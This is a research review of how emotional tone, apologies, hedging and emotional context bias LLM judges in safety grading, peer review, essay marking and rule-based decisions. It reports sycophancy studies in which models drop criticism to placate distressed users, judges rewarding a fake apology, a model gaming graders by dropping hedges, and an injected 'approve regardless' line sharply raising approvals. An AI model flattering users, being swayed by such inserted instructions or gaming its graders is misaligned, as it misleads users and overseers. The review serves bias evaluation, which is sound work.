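Emotional tone affected the typed decision models more than any other cue. When the better answer became emotional, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must be penalizing the emotional answer rather than just being distracted by it. Most of the LLM judges of 2024 had similar results, keeping 35% to 43% of their verdicts in the same situation.

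Five of these eight new models are Qwen language models that their developers fine-tuned to score options. A cheap judge built from a recent language model can therefore be about as sensitive to tone as judges from two years earlier. The typed decision models were 37 times cheaper than the 2026 LLM judges, which will make them attractive for grading in bulk.

Lukassen and colleagues found the typed decision models more biased than the 2026 LLM judges. This is encouraging for the newer LLM judges, but it covers the whole set of bias tests, and a judge can become less biased by position or majority opinion without becoming less biased by tone. They also found that both kinds of judge tended to fail on the same prompts, so someone checking an LLM judge for tone bias could use a cheap typed decision model to find the prompts most likely to cause problems.

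### Close pairs leave more room for tone

A simple model shows why tone should matter more when two answers are close in quality. Let d be the gap in quality as the judge perceives it, and t the penalty for emotional wording in the better answer. Suppose the judge picks the better answer with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − t))

With t = 1 and a small gap of d = 0.2, the probability falls from 55% to 31%. With a large gap of d = 4, it falls only from 98% to 95%.

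There is some general evidence for this. Most of the biases tested in CALM were weaker on its factual questions, and Lukassen and colleagues found that most of their tests mainly changed verdicts that the typed decision model had been unsure of.

The evidence is much weaker for tone. Ye and colleagues tested tone only on the factual questions, so there is no second dataset for comparison. On those questions, where the gaps were supposed to be large, tone had one of the strongest effects in the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's robustness rate was lower only when it was told that most people preferred one of the answers.

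The result for typed decision models is also evidence that tone affects more than close calls. In the simple model, an accuracy of 99% corresponds to a quality gap of about 4.6, and a fall to 42% requires a tone penalty of about 4.9, slightly more than the entire gap. These numbers are rough because they assume every pair has the same gap, but a tone effect that reverses more than half of all verdicts can't be limited to a few close pairs.

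A likely reason is that the better answer in CALM's factual pairs is mostly more pleasant to read, and an angry or frightened tone reduces that advantage. The same penalty might matter much less if the worse answer contained an arithmetic error. Researchers could test this by applying the same tone edits to pairs that differ in correctness and to pairs that differ only in style, with small and large gaps between the answers in each group.

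### Peer review

Conferences and individual reviewers increasingly use language models to review scientific papers, so a shift in tone could affect whether a paper gets published. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of confidence, which is an attitude rather than an emotion but is part of tone in the broader sense.

Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, in a more confident and a less confident style, with instructions to keep the content and length. Half of the papers had been accepted and half rejected. In one example, a problem that "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version "appears challenging" in the less confident one. Six LLMs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed one version at a time and gave it an overall rating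 from 1 to 10.

The reviewers strongly and consistently favoured confident wording. Their arguments about the two versions differed, as well as their ratings. Changing the reviewers' prompt didn't alter the direction or significance of any effect. In a parallel test, making papers sound as if a native or non-native English speaker had written them had a much smaller effect, which varied by model.

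The result may reflect a penalty for hedging more than a reward for confidence. Hedges rose from 1.5 per 1,000 words in the original papers to 13.6 in the less confident versions, and fell to 0.8 in the confident versions. Words that express certainty changed much less, from 1.9 per 1,000 words to 3.2 in the confident versions. A reviewer that penalized constant hedging but was indifferent to confidence would therefore also prefer the confident version. The less confident versions also scored lowest on an automatic check of factual consistency with the original (0.895, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones). Most of that difference disappeared when Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed the hedges and intensifiers before checking, which suggests that the content was largely intact.

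There is less evidence on negative emotion in papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers tended to undervalue research on negative topics such as bias and limitations. Human-written papers with more negative keywords in their abstracts got lower scores, while papers written by language models got higher scores when they had more of these keywords. These correlations compare different papers, so they can't separate the effect of a negative tone from that of a negative subject. A paper about failures needs words like "failure" whatever its tone. Scoring versions of the same abstract written in different tones would show whether tone itself affects the score.

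### Essay marking

Research on bias in automated essay marking seems to have focused on the writer's background and paid little attention to tone. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) had GPT-4o infer students' gender and first language from more than 25,000 argumentative essays. GPT-4o made larger scoring errors for non-native speakers when it correctly recognised them as non-native. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested a fine-tuned open-weight model on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test. The model's scores differed systematically by the writer's first language even among essays in the same proficiency band, although the study could not establish whether this was bias or a real difference in ability within the band.

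Tone could contribute to differences like these. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite linguistic research that found native and non-native writers use different expressions to signal certainty. If a marker penalizes hedging, and students with some first languages hedge more, the penalty will look like a bias against those students. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether this happens, because the essays also differ in grammar, vocabulary and argument.

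CALM's results don't transfer easily to essays either, because essay rubrics often give marks for style, and a personal essay about a frightening experience should convey fear. A fair test would be to rewrite the same essay in several tones and mark style separately. Only a change in the marks for argument and evidence would clearly be tone bias.

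## Apologies, hedging and confidence as misleading signals of quality

Judges may react to tone because tone is often a clue to quality. People who know a subject tend to sound surer than people who are guessing, and language models usually apologise when they refuse dangerous requests. A judge that has learned these patterns can use tone as a shortcut, and it will then misgrade answers whose tone doesn't match their quality.

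Suppose a judge has to sort 100 replies to dangerous requests into safe and unsafe. Fifty are safe, and 30 of those open with an apology. Only two of the 50 unsafe replies do. A judge that looked only for an opening apology would sort 78 of the 100 correctly (30 safe replies with an apology and 48 unsafe ones without).

Comparing this judge with human labels wouldn't expose the shortcut. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, point out that if most of the safe answers in a labelled dataset contain an apology, a judge can agree with people without being able to recognise safety. To test for this, they added apologies to answers and changed nothing else.

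### Apologies in safety grading

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges from five model families. Both work at Cohere, the company behind two of the judges, Command R and Command R Plus. Their data consisted of 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. They changed the answers in five ways that shouldn't affect safety, and called these changes artifacts:

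- **Apology:** a sentence before the answer, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this."
- **Authority:** a fake source.
- **Halo:** a friendly closing offer to help with something else.
- **Verbosity:** a longer version with the same meaning.
- **Position:** the same two answers in the opposite order.

Apologies are associated with safety because models often apologise when they refuse, and refusing is usually the safe response to a dangerous request. The inserted sentence apologises, but no refusal follows. In one example, it comes before a full set of tweets claiming chemtrails are real.

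The first test compared each answer with a copy that had an artifact added. The judge had to say which was safer or declare a tie, and a tie was always correct. The second test used answers from two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the artifact to every answer from one model and measured how much that model's share of wins changed. They ran each comparison in both orders.

The table shows the results for apologies. Positive numbers mean the judge favoured them. The last column shows how often the judge agreed with human annotators on the original pairs.

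| Judge | Answer against its apologetic copy (net win rate, %) | Change in a model's share of wins (points) | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 69 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | 70 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 65 |
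| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 68 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 62 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62 |

Agreement with human annotators was a poor guide to a model's robustness. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often but still strongly favoured apologies, while Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement but was almost unaffected by them.

### What the 98% figure measures

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's headline finding is that apologetic wording alone can skew a judge's preferences by up to 98%. This figure comes from the first test and describes GPT-4 Turbo (their results table gives 97%). It is a net win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the judge called the apologetic copy safer, minus the share in which it called the original safer. A net win rate of 97% means the apologetic copy won between 97% and 98.5% of comparisons, so GPT-4 Turbo almost never gave the correct answer,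 which was a tie.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, write that apologetic language can "flip safety preferences by up to 98%". Neither answer in the pairs behind this figure was safer to begin with, so it doesn't mean that an apology reversed 98% of the judge's verdicts or that unsafe answers beat safe ones at that rate.

The net win rate also shows how consistently a judge prefers apologies, but not how strongly, since even a faint preference can decide between otherwise equal answers. The second test is a better guide to practical harm, and its largest change was 15 points. That would take a model from 50% of wins to 65%, enough to make two equally safe models look quite different. It is also far more than random variation, which changed a model's share of wins by at most 0.6 points when the judges were rerun.

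Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used the same inserted sentence throughout, and it both apologises and claims to refuse, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. A judge that treated "I cannot respond" as a real refusal would be misreading the answer, which is a different problem from favouring an apologetic tone.

The shortcut explanation also fits only some of the results. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the fake source and the friendly closing offer because these also tend to appear in safe answers. About half of the judges marked answers down for the fake source, none clearly rewarded it, and the closing offer barely mattered in comparisons between models. Command R penalised apologies. Judges don't necessarily reward a cue that correlates with safety, so evaluators need to test each cue separately.

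An apology like this is addressed to the user, but researchers have also found that emotional appeals addressed to the grader can raise marks.

### Panels of judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested whether panels of judges deciding by majority vote would be more robust. One panel contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller ones. The third combined Command R Plus, chosen for its robustness, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen for their agreement with people and their opposite position biases.

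The third panel did best, though it still favoured apologies. It was much less sensitive to the artifacts than most single judges, and its 70% agreement with people was close to the best single judge's.

The individual judges' results suggest why. A majority vote cancels out biases that point in different directions, such as one judge favouring the first answer and another favouring the second. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B both favour apologies, so whenever both choose the apologetic answer in a pair, they outvote Command R Plus. The panel might also do worse on new data, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose its members using results from the same pairs.

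### EMBER and expressions of certainty

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) introduced EMBER, the first benchmark for how judges handle stated confidence, in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* They took the 20 expressions of certainty and the 20 of uncertainty that language models used most often, such as "I am confident" and "I'm not sure". GPT-4o inserted them into answers without changing anything else, and people checked the results.

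In the single-answer test, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and one of 2,000 answers from two AI systems, and had to say whether that answer was correct. The next table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's answers. Ideally, the "right" columns would be 100% and the "wrong" columns 0%.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, confident | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
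| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

Hedging made every judge less willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o rejected about 7% of the right answers when they were plain and 26% when they were hedged, even though the correct answer was in its prompt. (Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that liked these expressions. Their main table seems to have its right and wrong answers swapped for that judge, and their separate results for the two question sets, which the table above combines, show the usual penalty.)

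The pairwise test used 823 instructions, each with a correct and a subtly incorrect answer. Each answer could be plain, confident or hedged, which gave nine combinations. When both answers were plain, GPT-4o chose the correct one 93.3% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered this to 88.3%, and hedging the incorrect one raised it to 96.2%. For Llama 3 8B, the three figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%. On the signed measure s from the section on measurement, hedging made an answer lose about 4 more verdicts per 100 with GPT-4o and about 24 more with Llama 3 8B.

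Added confidence didn't help either. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 90.9% when the correct answer was confident and the incorrect one was plain. The judges generally preferred plain statements, then confident ones, then hedged ones.

The penalty for hedging can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers won 58.6% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo's. When Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

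Some of the hedges were strong enough to make rejecting the answer seem reasonable. About a fifth were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "seems unlikely", and the last can reverse a claim. These strong hedges probably don't explain most of the effect, though, because human graders barely reacted to hedging. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged versions of the same answers, while GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by about 10 points on the full set. The human test had only 100 questions, but a 10-point drop would have been hard to miss.

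Lee and colleagues tested two prompt changes with Llama 3 70B and report that both helped, but their figures are mixed. Asking the judge to reason first reduced the penalty for hedging a correct answer from 16.5 points to 7.7 in pairwise comparison, but raised it from 3.0 to 13.6 in single-answer scoring. Warning the judge that such expressions may be deceiving changed the penalty only slightly, from 16.5 to 14.2 in pairwise comparison and from 3.0 to 4.3 in single-answer scoring.

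### Later tests of hedging

The judge models tested in EMBER are now old, but some newer models also penalize hedging. The strongest recent evidence is the peer-review experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in which six models, including GPT-5.5, gave lower ratings to hedged versions of papers.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta et al., 2025) found a similar penalty in simulated job interviews. Seven fairly small models scored hedged and confident versions of the same answers on a five-point rubric. The hedged answers averaged 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28, so hedging lowered the score by about 20%. (The abstract gives 25.6%, apparently by dividing the gap by the lower score.) Candidates who hedged were also less likely to advance.

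The models' written reasons show that the penalty for hedging extended beyond style. One version of Llama praised the clarity of 8 of the 11 confident interviews and none of the 11 hedged ones, which may be partly fair, because phrases like "sort of" do make an answer less clear. But the model also credited 7 of the confident candidates, and only 2 of the hedging ones, with at least a basic grasp of the technical material, even though the technical content was the same in both sets.

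Kharchenko and colleagues worry that penalizing hedging could disadvantage women, who hedge more than men in some studies. The difference was small in the job-interview study they cite, where women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. The penalty would therefore do more harm to individuals who hedge a lot than to women on average.

The evidence on confidence is less consistent. EMBER's judges preferred plain answers to confident ones, but in JudgeBiasBench, confident wording in the worse answer misled every judge to some extent. The type of wording may explain the difference. EMBER used stock phrases such as "confidence level: high", which sound odd in an answer to a trivia question, whereas JudgeBiasBench made the whole answer more assertive.

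Nobody seems to have repeated the apology test on the judges of 2026, so it is unclear whether they still favour apologies as strongly.

### Should a judge penalise hedging?

The judge can usually ignore a cheerful or sad tone. Hedging is harder to handle because it can indicate how likely an answer is to be right.

Suppose two answers from the same source give different dates for a battle, and the judge doesn't know the correct one. The first answer states its date flatly, and the second hedges with "I'm not sure, but I think". If the source's flat statements are right 90% of the time and its hedged ones 60%, the judge should favour the first answer, because the hedge is the best evidence it has.

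The argument against penalizing hedges is that if developers train a model on these verdicts, it can raise its score by dropping its hedges without becoming more accurate. Its flat statements would then be right less often, so the judge could no longer use confidence as a clue to accuracy, and users would lose a useful warning. Lee and colleagues object to the penalty because it works against efforts to build models that are honest about what they don't know.

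Both arguments have limits. The first applies only when the judge can't check the answer. In EMBER's single-answer test, the judges had the reference answer, so they could check correctness without relying on the hedge. The first argument also depends on hedges reflecting real doubt, but Kharchenko and colleagues cite research suggesting that they are often a habit of polite speech.

The second argument still allows graders to penalize some hedging. A model that answers "I'm not sure" when asked for the capital of France misleads users about its reliability. If a model hedges every answer, users can't tell which answers are less reliable, just as they couldn't if it never hedged.

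So it seems better to ask whether the stated confidence was justified than whether the answer contains a hedge. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, does this. Let c be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let o be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is (c − o)². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

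which is smallest when c = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, claiming certainty gives an expected penalty of 0.40, and an honest 60% gives 0.24. Needless hedging costs something too. If the chance is 90%, claiming only 50% gives 0.25, compared with 0.09 for an honest 90%.

You can only check whether a model's stated confidence is justified over many answers. If a model says it is 60% sure and turns out to be right, you can't tell from that one result whether 60% was too low. An LLM judge looking at a single answer usually can't tell whether a hedge was justified, unless it knows how reliable the source is or how hard the question was.

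### What a rubric would have to specify

"Grade for correctness" leaves most of this open. A rubric that deals with hedging has to answer at least these questions:

- **Does a hedge affect the correctness mark?** "I'm not sure, but it's Paris" could get full marks, while "it's Paris or Lyon" arguably doesn't answer the question.
- **What is "I don't know" worth?** If it scores the same as a wrong answer, a model loses nothing by guessing.
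- **Does confidence get its own mark?** If so, the rubric has to say what level of confidence would be appropriate and how the judge is supposed to know.
- **How much does that mark count?** A medical service might care a lot about unjustified certainty, while a trivia game might not care at all.

The first three are easier to handle if the grader separates the answer from the confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a setup where one prompt extracts the final answer, the stated confidence and any refusal to answer, and a later step checks only the answer against the correct one. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) turns wording into a number with a prompt that asks a model to rate how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100, without using outside knowledge. Together, these methods would supply the c and the o in the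 Brier score.

The fourth question has no single right answer. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses appropriate caution as an example of a quality that depends on the standard people choose. In the study, 21 LLM judges compared pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate qualities. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given quality. So two judges may well both notice that an answer is hedged and disagree only about how much the hedging matters. Some judges had surprising priorities. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

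Stating in a rubric which qualities matter most may not be enough to change how a judge weighs them. When Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B a rubric based on the qualities that mattered most, its agreement with the reference labels rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but its weighting of the qualities moved slightly further from the target. For hedging, it is probably safer to have the judge mark correctness and confidence separately, and to combine the marks with a fixed formula.

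Setting the rubric before the judge sees any answers also helps. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges became more consistent when they wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair of answers. Without a fixed rubric, a judge could treat a hedge as sensible caution in one comparison and as weakness in the next.

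## Emotional material around the item being judged

Emotional material can enter a judge's prompt in several ways. Chatbot software may store a note that a user has been feeling low and insert it into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The user may have described a terrible week two messages earlier. A loan applicant may attach a story of hardship to the form, and a student may start a request for feedback with "I'm terrified of failing this."

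A model receives the answer and its surroundings as one stretch of text, so only the prompt or training can separate them. The prompt's writer can label the hardship story, put it in a separate field or tell the judge to disregard it. Developers can also help by training models to obey some parts of a prompt and treat other parts as material. Experiments are needed to show how well these methods keep the two apart.

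Four studies from 2026 appear at first to disagree about the effect of surrounding emotional material. In two of them, it changed moral verdicts considerably, while in the other two it barely affected decisions or answers.

### Replies to an emotional user

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, compared how seven models treated the same behaviour in two situations. They used 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. First, each model read a post with a request such as "Please comment on the narrator's actions in the situation described below." The researchers repeated this with five wordings of the request and took the majority verdict as the model's independent evaluation. Then the model received the post on its own, as if the user were telling their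 own story.

GPT-4.1 classified each response by whether it implied the person had acted wrongly. On a sample of 70 AITA responses, its labels agreed well with the majority label of three human annotators (kappa 0.775).

In one example, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the other jurors to convict. The independent evaluation describes this as highly unethical and possibly illegal. In the reply to the user, the only criticism is that disclosing the connection might have been a good idea. When the system prompt adds that the user has been feeling sad lately, the reply describes the juror's satisfaction as understandable.

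Every model was more lenient towards the user even without the emotional note. Llama 3.3 70B found the narrator at fault in 87.5% of its independent evaluations, but dropped that verdict in 46.3% of those cases when it replied to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped its at-fault verdicts least often, in 27.7% of cases. Shifts in the other direction were rare (4.0% for Llama and none for Claude). The scheme counts a reply that only offers sympathy as "not at fault", so in many of these shifts the model withheld criticism rather than telling the user they were blameless.

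Li and colleagues then added one of seven emotional states to the system prompt, and the models dropped more of their "at fault" verdicts. Averaged over the models, loneliness raised the rate of dropped verdicts by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash was affected most, with increases of 17.1 to 25.0 points depending on the emotion, and Claude and Llama were affected least.

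Joy also made models more lenient. The comparison prompt contained no note about the user, so any personal remark, even "The user has been busy lately," might produce part of the effect. The gap of about 5 points between loneliness and joy is better evidence of how much the kind of emotion matters.

Claude and Llama were the two most robust models. Claude barely reacted to a note in the system prompt, but its rate rose by 16.0 points when users mentioned their own distress in an earlier message. Llama's rate rose only slightly, but it started higher than any other model's, so its judgments were not very frank to begin with.

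The same researchers tested 400 posts from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, where people post views they expect others to reject. Emotional notes mostly made models stop taking a position, especially when the emotion was negative, and rarely turned disagreement into agreement. Gemini tended to restate the opinion and add that the issue was complex, while DeepSeek-V3 turned to the user's feelings. The most striking figure is for GPT-4o, which moved from disagreement to no position 63.2 percentage points more often when the user was angry. GPT-4o disagreed with only about 38 posts to begin with, so this increase amounts to roughly 24 posts.

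These results apply directly to a system that gives feedback to the person who wrote the work. They are weaker evidence about a judge that reports to someone else, because Li and colleagues never added the emotional notes to the independent evaluations.

### A narrator's feelings

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, asked models for verdicts directly. They started with 4,678 short situations from the same Reddit forum, all involving norms people disagree about. GPT-5.1 picked one positive and one negative emotion for each situation and added them with a fixed template. "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy…" and "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy…" Seven models rated the moral acceptability of the original and both emotional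 versions from 1 to 7.

The emotional material here is inside the text being judged, but it belongs in this section because it describes the state of the person telling the story and doesn't change the action.

The table shows the average change in rating, except in the last two columns. Those come from a second dataset, in which each group has four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but unreasonable to expect it because you cheated on him. The last two columns show how often the added emotion changed which pair the model rated higher.

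| Model | Positive emotion (points) | Negative emotion (points) | Order changed, positive (%) | Order changed, negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3 | 4 |

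In general, positive emotions raised ratings and negative ones lowered them. The measure of order changes slightly overstates the problem, because it also counts changes from the wrong order to the right one.

Remorse is the main exception, a negative emotion that raised acceptability ratings, presumably because a person who feels remorse knows that something is wrong. Relief tended to lower ratings, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator expected trouble. When Saim and Jiang left out these two emotions, the remaining negative emotions lowered ratings on average for every model.

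GPT-5.1's and Gemini 3 Flash's ratings changed little on average, but the spread of Gemini's individual changes suggests that it did not ignore the emotion. The standard deviation of those changes was about 1.1 points in both conditions, almost the same as Llama 3.3 70B's. Gemini's ratings therefore moved about as much as Llama's on individual situations, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. GPT-5.1's changes varied less, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

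Saim and Jiang suggest that such models read the emotion in light of the action. Pride in a questionable act can look callous, and fear can suggest conscience or difficult circumstances. Their results fit this idea. Without relief and remorse, the average effect of negative emotions grows from −0.24 to −0.47 for GPT-5.1 and from −0.17 to −0.37 for Gemini. The study didn't rate unchanged situations twice, so some of the spread could also be ordinary variation between runs.

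The design has two problems. The paper's main text describes independent ratings, but its appendix describes a prompt that displayed all three versions together and told the model to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", which encourages the model to rate the versions differently. GPT-5.1 also wrote the emotional versions, which makes the steadiness of its own ratings harder to interpret.

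The models may not have been wrong to react. One of the templates, "Out of [emotion], [situation]", includes a motive, and cutting a teenager off from the internet out of anger is arguably worse than doing it out of love. Under the definition of bias used so far, the motive changes Q, so a different rating isn't necessarily biased.

Four people rated 100 of the situations for comparison. Their mean rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Individual reactions to negative emotions ranged from a fall of 0.26 points to a rise of 0.85, although all four gave higher ratings when remorse was added. Four raters are too few to show how people in general react, but their ratings make it doubtful that the models simply copied a human habit of giving lower marks when a negative emotion is present.

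### Decisions with written rules

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) found almost no effect of emotion in a larger and in some ways more careful experiment. It tested eight models on nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage. In one case, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage. The rules require a score of at least 680, so the right decision is to deny the application.

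Each case came in three forms:

- **Emotional:** the file includes a vivid story about housing insecurity and personal danger.
- **Neutral:** the file includes a passage of about the same length on something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden.
- **Changed evidence:** the credit score rises to 700, so the right decision is now to approve.

The neutral form controls for the effect of adding text, which the study of replies to users couldn't do. The third form tests whether the models can change their decisions at all. The models changed their decisions correctly in 82.2% of these cases, and most of the failures came from two grade appeals with ambiguous documents.

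Let p_A be the share of favourable decisions with the emotional story and p_N the share with the neutral passage. Chun and Elkins call the difference the decision drift:

Δ = p_A − p_N

Over 16,564 valid responses, the drift was −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. More intense stories didn't produce more drift. In matched pairs, 2.9% of decisions differed between the two forms. These changes helped and hurt applicants about equally often, which is what random variation would produce.

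### Cohen's h and the comparison with people

The headline result is a Cohen's h of 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of people. Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small change in percentage points can be a large change in practice. A rise from 50% to 52% gives an h of 0.04, and a rise from 1% to 3% gives 0.15. By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

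Suppose a lender approves 34% of applications when the files contain no emotional stories. An h of 0.003 would raise that to about 34.1%, an h of 0.3 to 49%, and an h of 0.8 to 73%.

The contrast is real, but "100 times smaller than in people" is too precise, because nobody gave these nine cases to human decision-makers. The human figures come from published research on framing, much of which concerns the wording of gains and losses rather than hardship stories. The closest comparison Chun and Elkins cite is a meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues (2006) of 48 studies in which jurors were told to disregard inadmissible evidence, with effects of roughly 0.30 to 0.45. Even that comparison is imperfect, because inadmissible evidence is often relevant to guilt, while a story about a frightening neighbourhood is irrelevant to a credit score.

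### Taking the boundary away

In the main experiment, the prompt labelled the story as inadmissible and put it in its own block. The results might only show that the models follow instructions, so Chun and Elkins removed the label and the separate block one at a time.

With the heading "APPLICANT STATEMENT" and no instruction about how to use the story, the drift was +1.0 points (−2.5 to +4.6). They also deleted the rules that banned personal narratives and moved the story into the same data structure as the facts. With both changes, the drift was +2.4 points (−1.1 to +5.8).

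Chun and Elkins count anything within 3 points of zero as negligible, and they say these results fall within that range. The estimates do, but the intervals are wide enough to include a drift of 4 or 5 points. For a lender with 10,000 applications, a 5-point drift would change 500 decisions. It is fair to say that the labels weren't the main influence on the decisions, but the experiment doesn't show that they had no effect.

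A sad story did not change the models' decisions, but other stray text did. When the researchers inserted a line telling the models to approve regardless, favourable decisions rose from 33.8% to 84.8%, although Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost unaffected.

Training also seems to matter for the boundary. A base version of Qwen3 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, failed to produce a valid decision 68.3% of the time. This left too few valid decisions to show whether emotion would have swayed it.

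### The immigration extension

After reviewers raised concerns, Chun and Elkins added five immigration cases, covering family sponsorship, asylum deadlines, physical presence for naturalisation, registration for temporary protected status, and wages for skilled-worker visas. They left out rules with hardship waivers because a tragic story could be legally relevant under those rules.

This time there was a detectable drift of +0.8 points (0.4 to 1.1) in the applicant's favour across 14,183 responses. It was largest in the naturalisation case, at +2.1 points, and exactly zero in the asylum case, even though the asylum stories described torture and persecution.

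Llama 3 8B, which drifted by 6.1 points, accounts for most of the average drift. If the eight models were weighted about equally, it alone would add nearly 0.8 points to the average, leaving almost nothing for the other seven. The average is therefore reassuring for most of these models but quite misleading for Llama 3 8B. Anyone who uses a small model for this kind of work should test that specific model. Testing can be cheap, since the API calls for the main experiment cost $5.35.

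### Emotional openings and task accuracy

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence in front of ordinary test questions. For example, "I feel like crying over this mess" might come before a question about saving for a holiday. They used six emotions and six benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exams and social reasoning. The models answered the questions and didn't grade anything.

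Accuracy usually stayed close to its normal level. On the mathematics problems, the largest drop from an emotional opening sentence was 1.8 points, for an angry one with GPT-OSS. Moving the sentence to the middle or the end made little difference. Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy much more, by roughly 1 to 8 points. On the medical questions, "extremely sad" had about the same effect as "sad", and sentences written by people gave similar results to those written by GPT-4o.

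The results varied most on SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday interactions. The same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, and it did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on the five benchmarks they tried. That is a low bar, but the result suggests that gains and losses on individual questions partly cancel out.

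### Why the results differ

Llama 3.3 70B took part in all four studies, which makes it a useful point of comparison.

| Emotional material | Task | Result for Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Note about the user's feelings | Reply to the user's own story | Dropped 46.3% of "at fault" verdicts without the note, and modestly more with it |
| Narrator's feelings | Rate acceptability from 1 to 7 | +0.47 points (positive), −0.45 (negative) |
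| Applicant's hardship story | Apply written rules | +0.8 percentage points in favourable decisions (−0.9 to +2.5) |
| Emotional opening sentence | Solve a mathematics problem | 94.6% to 95.1% correct, against 95.0% without it |

The same model was sensitive in the first two rows and stable in the last two, so differences between models can't be the main reason for the disagreement, and much of it must come from differences between the tasks.

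The most plausible explanation is that emotion has less influence when the prompt or the problem determines the answer. A credit score of 672 is below 680 whatever else is in the file, but there is no comparable test for whether it was wrong to disown one's foster parents. In the simple model from the section on emotional wording, a clear rule makes the gap d so large that an ordinary emotional push t rarely changes the result.

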